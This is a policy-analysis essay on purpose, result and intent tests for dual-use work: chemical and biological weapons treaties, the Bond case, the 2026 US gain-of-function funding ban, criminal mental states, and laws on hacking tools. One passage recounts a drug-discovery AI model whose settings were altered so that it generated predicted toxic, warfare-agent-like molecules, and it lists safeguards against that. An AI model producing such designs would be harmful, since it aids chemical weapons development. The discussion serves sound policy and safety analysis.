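The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an older version of the purpose test. Its Article I bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means disease-preventing, as with vaccines.) The wording puts slightly more weight on whether a holding is justified than on what its owner intends. The article's second paragraph applies a design test to weapons and delivery equipment.

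The Biological Weapons Convention has neither schedules nor an inspectorate. Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a small sample. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the convention, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Control therefore depends largely on national measures, such as criminal offences and conditions on research funding.

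The chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty, so the OPCW can monitor work with them, but no comparable body can monitor work with anthrax.

### A thumb burn in Pennsylvania

The general purpose criterion binds governments, which must apply it to people through their own criminal law. Congress did so in 1998 by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word into a statute, section 229, which makes it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon. Offenders can go to prison for any number of years, and if a victim dies, they face life imprisonment or the death penalty.

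The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes a chemical weapons prosecution. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered the child of her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer and bought another on Amazon. On at least 24 visits over several months, she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her an uncomfortable rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes's only injury was a thumb burn, which she rinsed with water. The local police took no action on her complaints. Postal inspectors then put up cameras, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Bond pleaded guilty while keeping her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

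The case seemed to fit every part of the definition, since the chemicals could kill in high enough doses and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The appeals court rejected Bond's argument that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike", though it accepted that the government's reading could make the chemicals in every kitchen cupboard potential weapons.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against her but split six to three on the reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, declined to decide how far the treaty itself reached. He relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before a federal law takes over punishing local crimes, which American states normally handle. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault and harassment. Roberts found the statute's definition ambiguous because it was so much broader than the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon,"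 a term no ordinary speaker would use for what Bond did. Under the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

Roberts left room for other prosecutions. He mentioned a man who had enough cyanide to kill 450 people, and another whose homemade chlorine bomb forced the evacuation of a neighbourhood. He thought Bond's own chemicals might count as weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply.

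Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the majority had rewritten the law to get there. Congress had defined "chemical weapon", so in his view the phrase's ordinary meaning was irrelevant. Bond had toxic chemicals, she did not have them for a permitted purpose, and that was the end of the matter. He would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her, because he did not believe that the power to make treaties lets Congress pass laws it otherwise could not. (Justice Clarence Thomas joined his whole opinion, and Justice Samuel Alito the part on the statute's meaning.)

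Scalia also objected that the law, which had been "merely broad", was now "broad and unintelligible", and that people could no longer tell what it forbade. The majority looked at both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use, but the statute also covers stockpiling and possession, where there may be no use to look at. He asked what would happen if someone poisoned a neighbourhood water fountain with household detergent, or killed a politician's goldfish as a threat.

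Justice Scalia's reading of the text is more convincing, but his approach would have left the purpose test as broad as before, limited only by the bounds of congressional power. The definition is overbroad in *Bond* because it has no minimum scale. Bond's purpose was not in doubt, since she admitted to the attacks and plainly meant to hurt someone. Diplomats can ignore a thumb burn when the treaty is applied between states, but under a criminal statute that choice belongs to a prosecutor. The types-and-quantities check doesn't help in such a case, because it only limits the exception for permitted purposes.

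### Molecules that exist only as data

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published an experiment with a commercial AI model for finding new medicines. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that after they changed the model's settings, it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known warfare agents. The researchers made none of the chemicals, and they published to warn others about the risk.

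The general purpose criterion is awkward to apply to predicted molecules. A predicted molecule is not yet a chemical, so there is nothing to classify under Article II. But the treaty also forbids developing chemical weapons, and designing one on a computer for a hostile purpose might count as development. Urbina's group produced its file for research, but a poisoner could have produced the same file. Checking types and quantities helps expose a false explanation for a physical stockpile, but there is little to measure in a file.

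The OPCW's Director-General described AI as a priority and encouraged the organisation's scientific advisers to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying the subject and published its findings in March 2026. It warned that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The group was also concerned about commercial laboratories where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the experiments. A customer may never buy or handle a chemical, so officials may miss such work if they only monitor purchases.

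Some of the safeguards the group considered depend on capability, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and blocking requests to design prohibited chemicals. Others depend on purpose. For example, companies could check who their users are and, where appropriate, their stated reasons for using the software. The group's possible signs of misuse include anonymous access for sensitive queries and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The second sign is hard to recognise without knowing the purpose of the work. The group also counts accidents and ignorance as forms of misuse, which a test of intention would miss.

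It recommended that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals surrounding known warfare agents and predict their toxicity, so that it can prepare for new threats. That is close to what Urbina's group did, and the treaty permits it because the purpose is protection. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggested that it could contribute to certification standards to prevent misuse in chemistry.

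## Foreseeable results as the test for dangerous biology research

A peaceful purpose satisfies the Biological Weapons Convention, but the purpose of an experiment doesn't change how infectious a virus is. American policy on risky biology therefore judges experiments mainly by what they are likely to produce and gives little weight to why scientists do them. Since 2012 the government has extended this **foreseeable-result test** from a short list of microbes and toxins to almost any microbe that can cause harm. In July 2026 it also banned federal funding for experiments that had previously required extra review under the test.

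### Well-meaning scientists and dangerous results

The disputed experiments are usually called "gain-of-function" research. In the broad sense, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new property. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) gives the example of microbes altered to make human insulin. The disputes concern changes that make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more harmful or better at spreading.

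Scientists who do gain-of-function research usually want to understand diseases and prepare for pandemics, according to *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis. A biosafety official who asked about their aims would normally get a reassuring and truthful answer, but could believe it and still have good reason to worry. Van Anraat's case was different because his judges had to decide whether to believe his claim about the textile industry.

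One reason is that a microbe can escape by accident. The 2016 analysis treats this risk as independent of malicious use and perhaps easier to measure. Another reason is that someone else can misuse a published result. Two papers from 2012 brought this issue to public attention. Their research groups had made only a few changes to the proteins of H5N1 bird flu to let it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that anyone with basic virology skills could use the information to make a pandemic virus.

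### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, trace worries about the misuse of biotechnology to the first recombinant DNA work of the early 1970s. The list behind today's test comes from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved expert review: making a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to drugs, making it more virulent, making it more transmissible, enabling it to infect new hosts, helping it evade detection, and enabling its use as a weapon.

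The government's 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" required review of federally funded projects with any of 15 listed microbes and toxins if one of seven outcomes could be "reasonably anticipated". Weaponisation, the item on Fink's list that came closest to naming a purpose, was no longer a separate entry. Because of the word "reasonably", a scientist who had never thought about drug resistance still needed a review if a competent colleague would have expected the work to produce it. The list of agents was a capability test, and it meant that most biologists did not have to consider the seven outcomes.

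A list can't include a threat that nobody has recognised yet. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that oversight has to be flexible. The health department's 2017 rules used a description instead. They covered a pathogen if it was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and be highly virulent, and if an experiment was expected to make it more dangerous. Two scientists who advise the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

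In 2024 the government combined both approaches and widened them. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens". Other reactions were more favorable, partly because an earlier proposal had gone further and alarmed scientists who study cold viruses and herpesviruses. In a *Science* report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024), the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby called the policy "a very big step forward". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said it seemed to strike a good balance.

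The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, and the policy that followed in July 2026 replaced all the earlier ones.

| Policy | Which organisms | Which results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed microbes and toxins | Seven outcomes, if reasonably anticipated | Review |
| 2017 | Pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Greater transmissibility or virulence, if reasonably anticipated | Review before funding |
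| 2024 | More than 100 listed agents, plus pathogens likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease | Nine outcomes for listed agents, or greater pandemic potential | Review |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if sought, achieved or substantially likely, and if serious harm could follow | Ban on federal funding, with review for a lower tier |

### The definition of July 2026

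The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if that work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
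2. weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This second condition has to exclude a lot of research, because the definition of a biological agent is very broad. It includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, such as bread mould. Some of the outcomes are also very common in ordinary research. For example, adapting a human virus to infect mice, so that scientists can test a vaccine on them, changes the virus's host range.

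The three verbs set different tests. Suppose a team grows a flu virus in the presence of a new antiviral drug to learn how resistance might develop. The team "seeks" resistance if it is trying to produce resistant viruses. This is an intent test, but it concerns only the immediate result, so a team that hopes to protect patients still meets it. The team "achieves" resistance if resistant viruses appear, whatever it wanted or expected. The third test, "substantial risk", is the only true test of foreseeable results. The experiment may meet it if similar drugs have produced resistance before, even if the team would prefer the virus to stay vulnerable.

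Using all three closes some gaps. Researchers write their own grant applications, so if a rule covered only what they "seek", they could easily avoid it by describing the aim as understanding a gene. The risk doesn't depend on how they phrase the aim. But the policy doesn't define several of its most important words.

| Wording | What it asks | Does the policy define it? |
|---|---|---|
| "seeks" | Which result the researcher is trying to get | No |
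| "achieves" | What the experiment has produced | No, though a laboratory can often measure it |
| "substantial risk" | How likely the result is | No |
| "could result in significant negative societal consequences" | How much harm might follow | The consequences, but not how likely they must be |
| "could potentially result in" | Whether a project belongs in the lower tier | Not in these words |

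The lower tier, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent board has reviewed it to make sure it isn't the banned kind.

The policy defines a similar phrase, "has the potential", to cover outcomes that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If the same meaning applies to the lower tier, a project with a non-trivial chance of a bad result goes to the board, and one with a substantial chance is ineligible for federal money. The policy gives no figure or example to separate the two, so a project with a 10% chance of producing a drug-resistant virus could fall into either category.

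Its account of serious consequences is more helpful. Examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The consequences can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge.

A footnote brings the purpose of the research back into the test. The 2012 policy covered experiments that weakened immunity or a vaccine only if they had no clinical or agricultural justification, so medical research could be exempt. The new wording removes that exemption. Instead, under the footnote, a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against its negative consequences. The footnote doesn't specify how much benefit would be enough, or whether a benefit can take a project out of the banned category.

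### Attestations, audits and the duty to stop

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project falls into either tier and confirm the answer in writing. The university must also attest that it has evaluated the project and that the researcher answered correctly. If the project may fall into either tier, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding it, they also write a plan that changes the experiment to prevent a banned result. The independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in a public health emergency or a case critical to national security. (The policy's definitions add, confusingly, that this plan is not a way to allow "potential" research, although the purpose of the review is to decide whether such research can go ahead.)

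A biologist who signs an attestation about an experiment nobody has done is making a forecast, which can be honest and still turn out to be wrong. A chemical buyer who signs a false statement of purpose, by contrast, is lying. Officials would find it hard to prove that a mistaken forecast was dishonest, because they would have to show what the biologist expected at the time.

The board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations at random each year, though the policy sets no minimum. Agencies must also check the attestations for every proposal they are considering. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements will state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times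 its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money.

Because forecasts can be wrong, researchers must keep checking their results. If a project the board has not reviewed turns out to belong in the lower tier, the researcher should stop, analyse the risks and tell the agency. If the work may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This duty makes the word "achieves" workable, since an agency can't know what an experiment will achieve when it decides whether to fund it.

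The duty also gives researchers a reason to avoid some tests. A scientist who checks whether a modified bacterium has become more dangerous may have to report the result and lose the project. Export law has the same problem with sellers who avoid asking about their customers. The policy tries to prevent this by penalising failure to "recognize and report" an unexpected result, so ignorance is not automatically a defence. But this could also penalise a scientist who honestly missed a result that other experts would have missed too.

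The easiest way to avoid the ban is to use private funding. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its research and report private projects in either tier every year, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

### Research done only on a computer

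The ban doesn't apply to purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Scientists may use federal money to build models and software, and to design new forms of biological agents. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design and the laboratory work meets either definition.

Regulating laboratory work but exempting computer designs is practical because a university can inspect the materials, equipment and staff needed to make a virus. A computer file can't infect anyone, and a ban on dangerous designs could also stop a great deal of useful work on vaccines and proteins. But the exemption fits badly with the policy's own idea of harm. If knowledge can be a serious consequence, as the term "information hazard" implies, a detailed design for a more transmissible virus might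 be dangerous before anyone builds it. A researcher could also produce the design with federal money and leave someone with private funding to make the virus.

The exemption applies only to the ban. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, so a computational project still seems to need an attestation. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

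### What a search for "gain of function" finds

In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) tested how scientists use the phrase "gain of function", which officials might hope to use as a search term for dangerous research. They collected papers with the phrase in the title or abstract from PubMed, a database of medical research. After removing duplicates and very short abstracts, they had 20,099.

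They sorted these papers with lists of words associated with human genetics, microbes and policy. About 73% had terms such as "tumor" or "neuro" and no mention of a microbe. These were mostly about mutations in human genes, for example in cancer. The team checked the titles of the other 5,346 by hand, with help from software that picked out the names of organisms and diseases, and then read the abstracts or full papers that looked most relevant. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous gain-of-function research, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. The remaining 86 were experimental, and 47 of them were about drug resistance. The team judged that 15 of the other 39 met at least one of the seven criteria.

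That is fewer than one in a thousand of the papers that use the phrase, but the count could reasonably be higher or lower. The 15 exclude all the drug-resistance papers, although making an agent resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Most of those papers studied resistance in natural samples, but in five of them researchers had engineered resistance or used drugs to induce it. Adding these would raise the total to 20. On the other hand, the team counted papers that met the seven criteria without separately establishing that each could have serious consequences for society. One of the 15 seems unlikely to have such consequences. It describes baker's yeast with a gene from a disease-causing fungus, which let the yeast cross a layer of human cells in a laboratory dish.

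A keyword search also misses relevant work. Godbold and colleagues had been building a collection of dangerous gene sequences since 2005. From it, they found 62 papers in which researchers put such a sequence into a different species of microbe and gave it a property linked to disease. Most met the criterion for making an agent more harmful. Only 12 used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. The collection isn't a random sample of biology, so it can't be used to estimate how many papers a keyword search misses in general, but it shows that scientists often describe this work in other terms.

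A list of organisms would not have done better on these papers. Twelve of the 15 papers concerned viruses or bacteria, but none of the twelve involved a virus or bacterial sequence from the government's register of especially dangerous agents. The 2012 policy took its 15 agents from that register, so it would not have required a review of any of the twelve papers. It is less clear whether the policy would have missed anything important, since some of these experiments may have posed little danger outside the laboratory.

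### Three experts and 22 papers on viruses

If neither keywords nor lists work well, someone has to read the proposal and judge it. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, to assess 22 papers that seemed to describe moving a gene of concern from one virus to another. All three agreed that nine met the criteria and that six did not. They split two to one on the remaining seven.

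Actual disagreement may be higher. The most experienced specialist wrote an assessment of each paper first, and the other two then said whether they agreed, so their votes were not independent. All three were also judging published papers with known results, whereas a funding agency has to judge a proposal. The published table lists one poxvirus paper twice, once as a unanimous decision and once as a split, so the specialists may have assessed only 21 papers.

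Some of the disagreements come from the definition. In one experiment, researchers replaced a gene in vaccinia, the virus once used to vaccinate people against smallpox, with a related gene from monkeypox. The lead specialist thought the researchers had expected the new virus to suppress the immune system, but it didn't. An experiment like this may count as research that "seeks" a dangerous result but not as research that "achieves" one. Two of the three specialists decided it did not meet the criteria.

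Another disagreement concerned genes from a virulent cowpox strain that researchers had put into a much milder virus. The lead specialist doubted that the modified virus could be more harmful than the original cowpox. It could still be more harmful than the mild virus, and the policy's phrase "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" leaves unclear which of the two to compare it with.

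Experts disagreed on almost a third of these cases, so a researcher could sign a negative attestation in good faith and find that the board's reviewers take the opposite view. The policy refers to what people with relevant expertise "would expect", which assumes more agreement than this small exercise found. Godbold and colleagues think reviewers would do better with worked examples and a list of what dangerous genes do. That seems sensible, although they did not test whether these aids make reviewers agree more often.

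### The grants suspended in 2025

The government tried a broad version of the test before it published the new policy. The executive order of May 2025 required agencies to suspend research that might be dangerous. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, published its *Implementation Update* (2025), which explained how it would do so.

Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute identified projects that could meet the definition, then shortened the list to those they judged actually did. According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, this second step was inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list. The two lists correspond roughly to the two tiers of the 2026 policy. NIH suspended everything on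 the longer list, and so treated possible problems the same way as likely ones.

The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended grants, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis. Memoli flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension. In a letter that July, ASM said the orders had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had been doing safely for more than 40 years.

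Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the kind of outbreak the policy is meant to prevent. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of a *Science* report, points out that the disease usually spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it with antibiotics. But a common way of studying it fits the seven outcomes quite well. The tuberculosis bacterium is dangerous and takes 18 to 54 hours to double in number, so researchers often move one of its genes into a harmless relative that doubles in two to five hours and doesn't need the same high-security laboratory. If the gene helps the relative survive inside immune cells, the researchers have given a harmless microbe a property linked to disease. A strict reader of the policy could call this dangerous gain of function, although the researchers chose the method partly to avoid growing the real pathogen.

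The suspensions also included antibody studies that did not directly use a pathogen. It is harder to see how these studies met the definition. Their suspension may owe more to the cautious approach Memoli required than to the wording of the test.

### Objections and replies

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, makes the most direct objection to a foreseeable-result test. She points out in the *Science* report that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The policy addresses this by sending uncertain projects to the board and stopping them if the results are worse than expected. This is reasonable if the board is fast and the lower tier stays small. But universities that fear a five-year ban may send the board many harmless projects or advise scientists not to propose them.

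Gronvall says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the government means to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls for years, is less hostile but also finds the wording unclear. He said that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported similar complaints about the 2025 order, which Lipsitch had cautiously supported. The government had more than a year to respond, but the new policy still doesn't explain what a "substantial risk" is.

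ASM (2026) said the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Segal, who had welcomed the 2024 version, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better laboratories would reduce the danger of an accident but would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

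The health department welcomed the policy on its release and said it would keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests while applying strict safeguards to the riskiest work. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be assessing their own work. He has a point, because an agency that likes a project has a reason to see less danger in it. But an independent board still has to interpret the same undefined words, and the specialists in the virus study disagreed even though they had no funding decision to defend.

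Supporters can also argue that any precise wording would bring back the weaknesses of a list, because scientists could design projects to fall just outside it, as Nvidia did with chips. That is a good reason to keep the definition general, but not to leave out examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept "specially designed" as a general phrase and still published worked examples about fuel pumps and radiators.

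### Waiting for guidance in December 2026

Such examples could appear in the agencies' guidance, but the policy gives two deadlines for it, 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and says the board should exist within 90 days. The policy is dated 20 July, so the board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release on 28 July, which moves both dates back by eight days. The 180-day deadline falls in January 2027.

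By early December, neither the guidance nor the board's membership appeared to be public. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a separate draft on general laboratory safety, released in August, that would replace the agency's rules on work with recombinant DNA. Many laboratories would have to follow both that draft and the missing guidance.

The delay matters most to the scientists whose grants NIH suspended in 2025. About 40 projects were still on hold when the policy came out, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, and NIH has since paused at least several more. The agency will not process any of these projects under the new rules until it has issued its own requirements and the board is ready to review the projects.

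## Intent, knowledge and recklessness in criminal law

Someone who commits a crime can go to prison, a harsher penalty than the loss of federal grants that a scientist risks by breaking the 2026 biology policy. Prosecutors therefore normally have to prove a guilty **mental state**, meaning what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded for an act to be a crime. Criminal law has the purest intent tests for dual-use work, but legislators and judges have also made several attempts to make intent easier to prove.

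### One crashed controller, four mental states

American courts used to divide most crimes into those of "general intent" and "specific intent", terms that *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) criticises as vague and confusing. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed four clearer categories in its *Model Penal Code*, which it published in 1962 for states to copy.

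Suppose a state makes it a crime to cause a hospital computer to fail. A security tester runs a program that sends malformed messages to every device on a hospital's network, and the ventilation controller crashes.

| Mental state | What the code requires for a result | The tester |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | She wants the controller to crash so that she can demand money |
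| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants to test the printers, but has seen this model of controller crash every time |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She has read that the model sometimes crashes, and runs the program during operations to finish early |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk | She never opened the manual, which has a warning on its first page |

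If the crash came from a fault that nobody had discovered, she would have none of these mental states.

Proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. If a statute doesn't mention a mental state, the code requires at least recklessness. A conditional purpose still counts, so the tester can't avoid liability by saying that she would have crashed the controller only if the hospital refused to pay.

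Recklessness and negligence both depend on whether the risk was justified, so a jury can consider the benefits of the work. Running the program to trace an attack already spreading through the hospital might justify a risk that running it to finish early would not. Negligence is the closest of the four to a foreseeable-result test, because it depends on what the tester should have noticed. But it requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, whereas the biology policy can stop an experiment even when the scientist is very careful.

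### Proving what someone knew

Defendants seldom admit to a guilty purpose, so juries have to infer it from their conduct. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about synthetic drugs, the U.S. Supreme Court gave examples of evidence that can show what a seller knew, including earlier arrests, concealment, evasive behaviour towards the police, and knowledge that the product causes a high like that of an illegal drug.

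To show criminal intent, prosecutors in the hospital tester's case would look for a ransom demand, deleted logs or a rehearsal on the same model of controller. The rehearsal alone would prove little, since a careful tester would also try the program in a laboratory first. A contract to test the hospital's network would be evidence against such intent.

Some defendants avoid learning the facts that would make them guilty, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. American export law defines "knowledge" in similar words. The Supreme Court set out a stricter test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists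 and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court held that it was enough that a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a deep fryer it bought abroad, without American patent markings, and then asked a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying.

Wilful blindness would cover a chemical seller who suspects the buyer and tells the sales staff not to ask questions, but not one who is merely incurious or who sincerely believes an implausible story.

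### Offences that punish tools before any harm

Many countries punish people for making, selling or obtaining programs used to break into computers, because by the time a break-in happens, the program may already have thousands of users. These offences have to distinguish attackers from security testers, who often use the same software.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, deals with tools for committing computer offences. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively or specifically for crime, but thought this would be so hard to prove that prosecutors could seldom use the offence. They also rejected covering every program and making guilt depend only on the defendant's intent. They settled on programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the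 treaty's computer offences.

The drafters expected this design test to exclude most dual-use programs. They added an intent test because companies sometimes make attack programs for legitimate reasons. Under the intent test, the defendant must directly intend that someone use the program to commit an offence. Article 6 also excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. A country may make possession a crime only when a person holds a minimum number of such programs. According to the report, the number counts as evidence of criminal intent.

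Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, liability depends on what a person intends or believes about an article's use, not on what the article was designed to do. An "article" includes any program or data. It is a crime to make or supply one intending it for a computer offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such an offence. It is also a crime to obtain one intending to use it that way. The original 2006 text covered obtaining an article only with a view to supplying it, so an attacker who downloaded a program for personal use was outside the offence until Parliament changed the law in 2015.

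### How a German court narrowed the "hacker paragraph"

Germany implemented Article 6 in 2007 through section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison. It is now two, according to the *Positionspapier* (2024) on the section by Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party.

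The word "purpose" alarmed people who worked with such programs every day. The government had said that crime need only be one of a program's purposes. Three people challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One managed a company that broke into clients' networks to test them, partly with malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who gave security tools to his students and posted the tools on his website. The third used Linux and feared that installing nmap, a common program for mapping the machines on a network, might be a crime.

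The court's decision, *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), held that a program's purpose depends on its developer's intention. Someone must have written or modified the program to commit one of the listed offences, and that intention must be visible from outside, for example in how the program works or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, isn't enough. The judges supported this reading with dictionary definitions of "purpose" and the parliamentary record.

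The professor and the Linux user had shown only that their programs could be misused, so section 202c did not apply to them. The origin of the company's malware suggested that it was written for crime, but the manager was not preparing a crime, since his clients had agreed to the tests. The court advised that thorough records of the work and the client's permission would reduce any remaining risk of prosecution.

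The court rejected all three complaints as inadmissible because none of the complainants faced a real risk of punishment. The narrower reading therefore appears only in the reasons for the decision. It still carries weight because the judges said that a reading based on suitability would violate the constitutional rule against punishing people for conduct outside a statute's wording.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program has no single purpose and that everything depends on how someone uses it. The court avoided part of this problem by looking at the developer's intention, but a developer can hide that too. The court treated the name "security analysis tools" as a sign that the professor's programs were legitimate, but a malware author could choose the same name. A judge would then have to look for the author's real aim in the code or the sales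 methods.

### The same program in two people's hands

The table compares how the three laws treat an attacker and a tester who hold the same program. It covers only the offences about tools. An attacker who then breaks into a computer can commit a separate crime under all three laws.

| Situation | Budapest Convention | United Kingdom | Germany after 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker downloads an ordinary network scanner | Usually no offence | Offence, if the attacker intends to use it for a computer crime | No offence |
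| An attacker downloads malware to break into a company | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| A tester downloads the same malware for a client's test | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| The tester then posts the malware on a public website | Offence only if the tester intends someone to use it for crime | Offence if the tester believes that criminal use is likely | Offence if the tester expects criminal use and accepts it |

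British law makes it easier to prosecute attackers who prepare with ordinary software, because no one has to classify the program. Under the German rule, they can't be prosecuted until they do something else illegal. But someone who publishes an ordinary scanner in Germany doesn't have to predict what strangers will do with it.

The Berlin professor assumed that a small proportion of his students used the programs for illegal access, and he had heard of actual cases. The BVerfG didn't have to decide whether he accepted this, because his programs were outside the section. A British court would have to decide whether he believed that the programs were "likely to be used" for an offence. If the phrase applies to each copy, he probably didn't, since he assumed that most students used the programs legally. If it means that at least one copy will be used for an offence, he came close to admitting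 that he believed it. The second interpretation would threaten developers of popular tools more than those of obscure ones, because the more users a tool has, the more likely it is that one of them is a criminal.

German law has a similar problem once a program qualifies as malware. The section requires only "conditional intent", which means that a person foresees a possible crime and accepts it, even without wanting it. The court thought such intent would be easy to infer if someone posted malware openly online. A researcher who publishes a working attack to warn others could therefore be at risk, but could safely give it to a client.

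### Good motives without permission

Under section 202a, the basic German offence of gaining access to protected data, permission matters more than motive. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society (GI), that a volunteer who reports a security flaw may also be confessing to unauthorised access. According to heise online's *CCC*, a programmer was convicted under section 202a in the "Modern Solution" case, which involved a serious flaw in a company's e-commerce software.

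Getting permission first can be difficult. Products often contain components from several manufacturers, all of whom may have to agree. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which researchers contacted product managers and more than half did not reply. An independent researcher who tried something similar heard back from 15%.

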